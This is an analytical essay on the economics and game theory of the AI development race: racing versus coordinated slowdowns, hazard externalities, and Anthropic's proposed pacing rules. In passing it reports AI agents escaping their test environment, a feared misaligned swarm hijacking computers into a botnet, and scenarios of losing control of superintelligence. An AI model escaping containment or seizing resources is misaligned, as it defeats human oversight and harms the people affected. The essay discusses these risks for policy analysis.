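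Gan took two of his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. He assumed developers going at full speed put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. All of these numbers are assumptions rather than measurements, so the results that follow show only what those assumptions imply.

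Delay has two opposite effects in the model. It gives safety researchers more time, and a year of their work at the 5 percent level cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. But it also exposes the world to each dangerous AI system for longer, so slowing down would only add to the risk if safety researchers learned nothing.

Slowing down also takes a larger cut in research than one might expect. A developer that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22 months instead of 18. Its stock of chips doubles every six months, so a slower developer has far more computing power when it reaches the later stages. Research also has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace.

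To compare the benefit of delay with its cost, Gan defines the value of a month. Let H be the cumulative hazard, which is the danger at each moment added up over the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If x is the research share and T(x) the length of the takeoff, the value of a month is

V(x) = H′(x) / −T′(x),

the amount by which H falls for each month that developers add by doing less research. At a research share of 50 percent, V is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month.

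A developer also wants to win a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half of what the industry will be worth at the end. The developers split the other half equally, whoever wins. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. A developer one year ahead of both its rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

Suppose all three developers are racing and one delays by a month. Its models account for a third of the industry's hazard, so the chance that everyone gets through the takeoff rises by about 2.75 percent of its current level. The developer's own prospects also fall by about 2.75 percent. It loses 0.25 percent because it waits longer for its money, and 2.5 percent because a rival is more likely to win. The gain and the loss cancel, so it has no reason to slow down. Its rivals would gain both the extra safety and better odds of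 winning.

Now suppose that all three delay by a month together. The chance of getting through rises by about 8.3 percent of its level, everyone's odds of the prize stay the same, and each developer loses only the 0.25 percent from waiting. In general, with N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a contest strength κ and a prize that makes up a fraction π of the industry's value, racing developers refuse further delay unless

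V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule that binds all developers, they would accept more delay whenever V ≥ r. Gan calls these thresholds hurdles. The racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, made up of 0.25 for waiting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. The common rule's hurdle is 0.25 percent a month.

### Racing compared with a common rule

Because the two hurdles are so far apart, the outcomes are too:

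| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

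The common rule nearly stops capability research for years, even though Gan chose it to maximize the developers' own joint payoff. He left out the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else and what customers would lose by waiting. If governments tolerated only a year's delay, almost half the takeoffs would still end in catastrophe.

Raising the safety budget still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if developers remain free to choose their speed. With 25 percent of computing power going to safety instead of 5, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. Racing developers respond to the greater safety by raising their research share to 75 percent, all the remaining computing power, and their chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan therefore objects to agreements that cover safety controls but not speed, such as the White House accord of September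 2026.

Many people would consider 75 percent far too high an estimate of the risk, so Gan also repeated the calculations with a 25 percent risk at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69, which is still large.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Companies do slow down alone for short periods. Axios reported that OpenAI paused model training in July after its agents escaped their test environment. The July letter's signers worried about whether anyone could slow down alone for long enough to matter.

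If one developer alone in Gan's model cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A milder cut by one developer, to 10 percent, similarly achieves 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

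Cutting the risk by 18 percentage points would greatly benefit the world, but the developer that did it would be worse off. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even counting the greater chance of survival, while each rival's would roughly double. If all three followed the common rule, each would expect more than three times what it gets by racing. But a voluntary promise to follow the rule wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

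Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single firm can do. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds that competitors may speed up instead. With three developers, if one slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up when it is worth less. Nobody has measured that ratio for real AI companies, so a developer that slows down can't be sure the others will follow.

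### If developers published everything

In one arrangement in Gan's model, developers slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone limiting their speed. Each developer publishes every capability finding immediately, so they all work from the same frontier.

This removes the contest, because no developer can get ahead by doing research that its rivals receive the same day. It also removes the hazard externality. If one of three developers does a little extra research, the shared frontier moves a third as far as it would if all three did, so the developer gets a third of the benefit of earlier arrival and faces a third of the added danger. It therefore weighs benefit against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would, and stops at the same point.

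Gan calls this open source "in its ideal form", and real companies fall well short of it. A developer that delays publishing a discovery has a head start in the meantime, and companies that keep some research to themselves have a reason to race in private. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out. People who want the United States to keep its lead over China would find this problem decisive. The result is more useful for explaining why developers race, since it implies that they hurry because they can keep what they find.

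### How much of Gan's result is assumed

Gan estimates that the contest for the prize accounts for most of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share is 91 percent if he removes it first and 39 percent if he removes the hazard externality first, for an average of 65 percent. In the case with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap.

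These shares depend on an assumption Gan made. He had no data on how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, so he assumed that racing developers have a research share of 50 percent and picked the contest strength that would make them choose it. Waiting and the hazard externality explain 0.75 of the 8.3 percent hurdle, and he assigned the remainder to the contest. Gan acknowledges that the contest's share of the hurdle is "set largely by the calibration target". If real developers hurry because investors are impatient or because their governments want to beat China, this method would count all of that as the contest for the prize.

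Developers might also hurry because they don't think the danger is so great. In the model, they all race despite knowing that it has a 75 percent chance of destroying everything they own, which only a very valuable prize could explain. But if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, Gan finds that waiting and the hazard externality are enough to push the research share past 50 percent with no prize at all. He cites surveys of AI researchers that found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, and argues that his 75 percent should be higher because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. Still, executives act on what they believe, and those who believe the surveys would race even without a prize to win. Making companies pay for the danger they create might then slow them down more than sharing out the prize would.

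The calibration has other limits. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes developers settle on a research share of 50 percent. If Gan keeps the original contest strength for these short takeoffs, they choose the maximum share of 95 percent. He also fixes each developer's research share for the whole takeoff and leaves out revenue from customers. Racing developers go faster than they would jointly choose in every case he reports, but the figures of 18 and 69 months are much less secure.

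### When the danger is high enough to stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can change course in response to a rival, unlike in the models by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues. Two firms advance their technology until they stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other has stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, while the danger depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is.

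At each moment, a firm weighs how much further progress would raise its profits against the chance of disaster. Suppose another month of progress would raise all its future profits by 3 percent, assuming its rival stays where it is. The firm continues if that month carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. At 4 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

If racing were more dangerous, each of the first two firms in this section would do whatever it expected the other to do. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent when one firm races and 60 percent when both do. A lone racer now gets 45, less than the 47.5 from a mutual pause, so a firm that expects its rival to pause will pause too. If it expects its rival to race, it will race as well, because racing gives 20 and pausing gives 5. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each firm will pause if it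 is confident that the other will.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms that can see each other will both stop by the point where the danger outweighs the profits. A firm can stop first at that point without losing the race, because its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. The two firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and they count only their own losses, so they may stop far too late for everyone else. If the danger never outweighs the profits, they may not stop at all. The proof requires each firm to know how great the danger is and to see immediately that its rival has stopped. If firms find out only after a delay, each would rather stop second.

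## The case that racing is against the racer's own interest

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who has surveyed hundreds of AI experts, thinks an arms race is the wrong model for AI development. People who say that no one can slow down alone often use that model, in which each side has to arm because the other might. Grace wrote in Time in May 2023 that a country can at least hope to win an arms race, but the winner of a race to advanced AI may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because someone clumsier might do it first.

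AI companies are hurrying, but they may be wrong about what hurrying will get them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. Developers who say they have to win use that claim to justify the risks they impose on other people and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless. Grace replies that neither conclusion follows unless going fast is the best selfish choice.

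### Three games

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses three simple games to show how danger changes the choice of whether to race. In the arms race, a player spends one unit to build weapons, and whoever has more weapons takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", if anyone builds, both players lose ten units. In the "safety-or-suicide race", if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the ordinary arms race follows.

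| Our payoff | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only we build | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

We should always build in the arms race, never build in the suicide race, and do whatever the rival does in the mixed game, which makes the mixed game an assurance game. If Grace's other numbers stay the same, copying the rival is best at any chance of destruction between 45 and 90 percent, not just 50 percent. Players should always build if the chance is lower and never build if it is higher. She made up the numbers, so we can't use them to tell which game AI developers are in. But anyone who argues that we must race because we have a rival is assuming that the danger is low enough.

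### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The two firms competing for a prize of 100 both raced because a catastrophe would cost them nothing except the prize. Suppose that it would also cost each of them a further loss L. All the other numbers stay the same, so the risk is 5 percent if both pause, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. Our firm's payoffs are now:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
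|---|---:|---:|
| We pause | 47.5 − 0.05L | 8.5 − 0.15L |
| We race | 76.5 − 0.15L | 40 − 0.20L |

If the rival pauses, racing gains us 29 (76.5 − 47.5) but adds 10 percentage points of risk, so pausing is better when 0.10L is more than 29, which means L is above 290. If the rival races, racing gains us 31.5 (40 − 8.5) and adds only 5 points of risk, so pausing is better when 0.05L is more than 31.5, which means L is above 630.

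Below 290, both firms race. Between 290 and 630, they are in an assurance game. Above 630, each firm should pause even if it is certain the other will race.

In the assurance game, a larger loss, L, means a firm can pause with less confidence that its rival will too. When L is 300, a firm should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 94 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to about 51 percent when L is 400 and 5 percent when L is 600.

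A loss of 290 is almost three times the prize. Shareholders can't lose more money than they invested, so most of that loss would have to be things that don't appear in a company's accounts, such as the lives of its executives and their families.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the strategic case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. It argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

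Racing could provoke a war. If one state's superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack that state's data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rival didn't understand the stakes, but then the rival wouldn't be racing either. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it still expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. A rival that could steal the finished model would have less reason to attack, but the theft would give it superintelligence too.

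Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The country that wins the race could also lose control of its AI, and an AI that could defeat any foreign army could defeat that country's army too. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Racing can therefore produce such an advantage only if AI improves very quickly, and researchers would then have the least time to work out how to control it.

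The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman identify is to democracy. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup much easier. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be among those few.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think states are in an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

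They also describe a case in which a self-interested state would race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead. If an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent, the United States would stop by the same reasoning. The case against racing therefore depends on how much influence each side has over the other.

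### Less to win and more to lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs.

Critics of racing lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think its advocates underestimate the danger. Advocates often hope researchers will work out how to make AI do what its designers intend. But obedient AI could still help a small group seize power, provoke a preventive war or gradually displace people from the institutions they run. Preventing those outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are harder to speed up than software development.

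Racing also undermines technical safety research. Much of that research is testing whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it. Researchers also have less time to study each model. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long at each level of capability before stronger models replace the current ones.

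Next, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. If AI improves in many small steps, being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate, and a state might need to be at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15. The rival could prevent such a gap by stealing models or sabotaging data centers. A sudden burst of self-improvement might open the gap anyway, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case the leader couldn't use it to dominate anyone.

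After these two changes, a side whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is still never the worse choice. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the dangers further and might ease international tensions. But they don't estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is. They add that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case against racing without relying on cooperation.

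Rendall and colleagues take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that will race whatever happens, because they don't think such a rival exists. A state that races convinces others that they need to race too and that mutual restraint is impossible. In July 2025, they argued that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models. In October 2026, they still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

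This argument is stronger for governments than for companies. A government that hasn't started racing may never start if nobody alarms it. But the leading American companies already compete on every new model.

### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues model two states that may not be equally strong. Each state chooses whether to race or pause, and the outcome depends on four quantities:

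- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- The technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the better the weaker state's chance of winning.

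A state that pauses can still win in this model, because it keeps working slowly and with complete safety. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues used their own judgment to choose this figure after looking at surveys. In those surveys, the median forecast of human extinction was about 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of some comparable disaster.

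If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability, so it can overtake a rival whose lead is smaller than that. The model produces four situations. In "Preemption" both states race, in "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Subversion" the leader pauses while the state behind it races. The fourth, "Trust", is an assurance game. The table applies the model's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

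| Capability gap | Both race | Trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues find that racing dominates when the two states are close, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. This is bad news if American developers are as close together as Amodei thinks. At a gap of 0.1, racing is the only stable outcome until a catastrophe is almost three times as bad as a safe win is good. A mutual pause is easier between exact equals than between states slightly apart, because the state slightly behind gains more by racing and is less likely to win and so to cause the catastrophe.

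When the gap is 0.2 and C is 2, the leader does better by pausing, even though the laggard races. If both states race, the leader wins 88 percent of the time. If only the leader pauses, it still wins 62 percent of the time, and those wins never cause a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. The laggard races because it gets 0.21 by racing and would get only 0.12 by pausing. The leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent, but it also raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

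A smaller prize makes restraint easier. When the racers are equally matched and the prize W is 1, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of 1.6. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers that threshold to about 0.8, and so does doubling the technological uncertainty.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. They cite opinion polls, experts' warnings and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. But most of the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration published its plan to win the race. Concern about a catastrophe can also grow a great deal and still be too weak to make a state stop racing.

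### When ruin cancels out

In all the versions of the two-firm example above, a firm that pauses against a racing rival at least makes a catastrophe less likely. It may not. If the rival is going to release a dangerous AI anyway, our firm could end up just as dead after pausing as after racing. Suppose that one racer alone brings the full 20 percent risk:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
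| We pause | 47.5 − 0.05L | 8 − 0.20L |
| We race | 72 − 0.20L | 40 − 0.20L |

If the rival races, we lose 0.20L on average whether we race or pause, so L cancels out of the comparison. Racing is then better by 32 however large the loss from a catastrophe is, even a million times the prize. If the rival pauses, racing gains us 24.5 but adds 15 percentage points of risk, so we should pause when L is above about 163. A mutual pause is therefore stable at a smaller loss than before.

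Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of the AGI race on this cancellation. Two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is not safe, each player loses D. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

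Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same for both. When a player compares leading with following, it disappears, and leading is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

But leading is worth more than nothing only when

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A player in it deploys although it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by following. For example, suppose I is 10, π is 80 percent, D is 100 and S is zero. A player will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but deployment doesn't break even until AGI is worth 37.5. If AGI is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Raising D to 1,000 moves the break-even point to 262.5 but leaves the point of deployment at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

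Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. He also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only convince the players that D is larger. A player that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. With the same numbers, a player that gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and its rival 70 percent would deploy even a worthless AGI, just to keep the rival from deploying one.

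These results depend on which outcomes the players can compare. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the chance of ruin is the same whoever deploys. He also takes the rival's acceleration as given, so a player can only lead or follow, and AGI arrives either way. In the two-firm example, this means considering only the column in which the rival races. Tan acknowledges that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation found that cooperation can be stable when players choose before the race begins.

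Whether to wait also depends on when the rival would deploy. In Tan's model, π rises as researchers spend more time on safety, but the leader's and the follower's payoffs use the same π, as if the rival would deploy at the moment we decided not to. If the rival would take another year, safety research might raise π from 80 to 85 percent by then. The ruin terms would then differ by 0.05D, and a large enough D would again be a reason to wait.

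Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. He would rather change the payoffs by making the leader post a large sum that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or by sharing the prize. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the value would raise the point of deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, where the two players together break even. But the two-firm example suggests he is too pessimistic about pauses. Once L is above 163, neither firm wants to break a mutual pause if it is confident that the other is keeping to it.

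### What the disagreement comes down to

People who disagree about whether racing is self-defeating often disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. If all the risks in the original two-firm example were a tenth as large, a mutual pause would be stable only if L were above 3,890, rather than 290. Jensen Huang sees no chance of AI ending the world by 2030, so by his estimate no value of L would make a pause stable. Two leaders facing the same rival can therefore reach opposite conclusions, each correct given their own estimate of the risk.

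Executives may also disagree about whose losses count. If the rest of the world would lose 100,000 on the firms' scale in a catastrophe, an executive who weighted that loss at 1 percent of the firm's own would add 1,000 to L. That is enough to justify pausing against a racer in the original example. But an executive who cares about the rest of the world might instead race because of what a rival's victory could do to it.

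The hardest question is how much one side's restraint lowers the total risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when both firms race. If one firm's pause lowers it to 10 percent, pausing is better for that firm when L is above 310. If the pause lowers the risk only to 19 percent, L has to be above 3,190. If it doesn't lower the risk at all, L cancels out, as in Tan's argument.

Restraint can lower the risk even when the other side wins, because one side's safety research can make the other's AI safer. Grace tested this in a model where a rival puts all its effort into making AI more capable and none into safety. If we put all our effort into safety, we lose any chance of finishing first, but half of our safety work benefits the rival. Even if AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, our best choice in the model is to go as slowly as possible, because a fairly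 safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory for us. Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good, and a rival might ignore our research. But a developer that publishes safety methods its rivals use has a better selfish reason to slow down than one that just drops out.

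## The case for staying in front and slowing down from there

Anthropic's founders also think a developer can make its rivals' AI safer, but they want to do it while leading the field. In a statement Lawfare quotes, the company calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. Being ahead would let such a developer set an example and give it room to slow down later.

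### The race to the top

Amodei calls the first part of this strategy the "race to the top", and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that rivals can adopt them, and its analyses of risk so that the public can judge the industry better. It also adopts practices that attract good staff, and Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure, and compares the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organize it.

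According to Amodei, all this works from any position but best from the lead. He also admits that a leader speeds up the whole field, so a careful leader makes its rivals both safer and faster. Suppose its example cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 24 percent, but the extra competition brings AGI forward by a year. If safety researchers could have used that year to cut the risk from 30 to 22.5 percent, the world would have been better off without the careful leader. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Amodei's belief that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy is hard to check.

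There is some evidence that others follow. The heads of three rival developers endorsed Amodei's September essay within a day, and that month's White House accord recommended outside evaluators like those Anthropic had just promised to admit. But companies can also follow one another in lowering their standards. In July, reviewers found that developers, including Anthropic, had weakened their promises to pause.

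Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run a "race to the top", and so draws others into both races. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If the race to the top works from second place, as Amodei concedes, Anthropic could give up the lead and keep much of its influence.

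### Three steps toward a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, but by September he was asking for one. He gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a misaligned swarm would attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought researchers could now make good use of extra time, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

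His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
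3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Coordination among democracies needs companies to agree on what to measure, and Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Carnegie Endowment) that they haven't. Companies could limit how capable models become, how much computing power goes into research, or how each company divides its resources between current products and new systems. They would then need a way to check compliance, and a government willing to turn the agreement into law so that no company could defect.

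No government volunteered. Within days, President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion, because the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Those controls would protect the lead that lets American companies slow down, but they also make China less likely to cooperate. Singer thinks Beijing may still change its mind if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behavior in their own models.

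### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
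3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. The government blocks models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He calls it a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He sees no harm in developers using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without any human understanding the process. The wait would slow research without stopping it, since staff could keep using older models.

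Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time the wait would add. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are the medians of wide ranges, and he would like a longer wait.

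He supports the rules on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, but he doubts that blocking models at capability thresholds would work yet. Nobody can measure the risk of a model well enough to avoid contested judgments. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which inspectors could count.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of these principles, with a 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run. In November, Amodei still rejected a general pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

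### How to spend a lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its rival keeps up its usual pace. The leader can stop for six months before the rival draws level, or it can go at half speed for a year. Either way, it gives up six months of progress. In general, if a leader n months ahead slows to a fraction f of its normal speed, the rival draws level after

n / (1 − f) months,

and by then the leader has given up n months of progress.

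This assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader, but rivals learn from leaders. A rival that steals the leader's newest model, or trains its own model on that model's answers, could catch up in less than n months. But a rival that relies on a steady supply of the leader's discoveries will slow down when they stop coming. The AI Futures Project thinks this second effect is large. It estimates that Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. China would then be advancing at one-third to two-thirds of its present speed.

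Theft could make the lead worth very little. Like Aschenbrenner, the AI Futures Project thinks American developers' security is too weak, so China might steal superhuman AI right after an American company built it. If companies slowed down to secure their systems, they might end up with a longer effective lead than if they had raced.

Amodei estimates that American developers are much further ahead of China than of one another. Anthropic alone could therefore slow down by only a few months before an American rival overtook it. American companies can use their longer lead over China only if they all slow down, which is why Amodei's plan depends so much on coordination among democracies.

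Even if American developers slowed down together, they could soon use up their lead over China. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up anywhere from less than half to all of a four-to-eight-month lead if it delayed the later of Lifland's two milestones by three and a half to five months. Slower American progress would also slow China, so the lead might shrink by less. Anthropic wants to extend the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China, and argues that the main task for democracies is to avoid wasting the advantage in computing power they already have.

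A leader could continue slowly after a rival has caught up, but Amodei treats that point as the limit because he thinks a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, since an army also needs factories, energy and supply chains. The United States could delay for longer than its whole lead if being a month or two behind would do little harm, but using up even the whole lead would be unsafe if superhuman AI can turn a month into a decisive advantage.

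### Whether a year is enough

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks it will take many years, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. So a strategy that relies only on using the lead to slow down can reduce the danger but can't make it very small.

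Gan took his 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which supposed that domestic rules could lower that risk to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The figures are illustrative, but they show why someone could support domestic pacing and still consider it a poor substitute for a treaty.

The group proposed several ways to slow American companies:

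- The government could order a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers.
- It could require them to use, say, 70 percent of it for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish.
- Alternatively, it could allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Eventually, outside assessors could estimate the danger each company creates, and the government could set a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

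In August, members of the group disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately. By December, Lifland was recommending a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and convince China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international deal. American companies would resume work only if the negotiators failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

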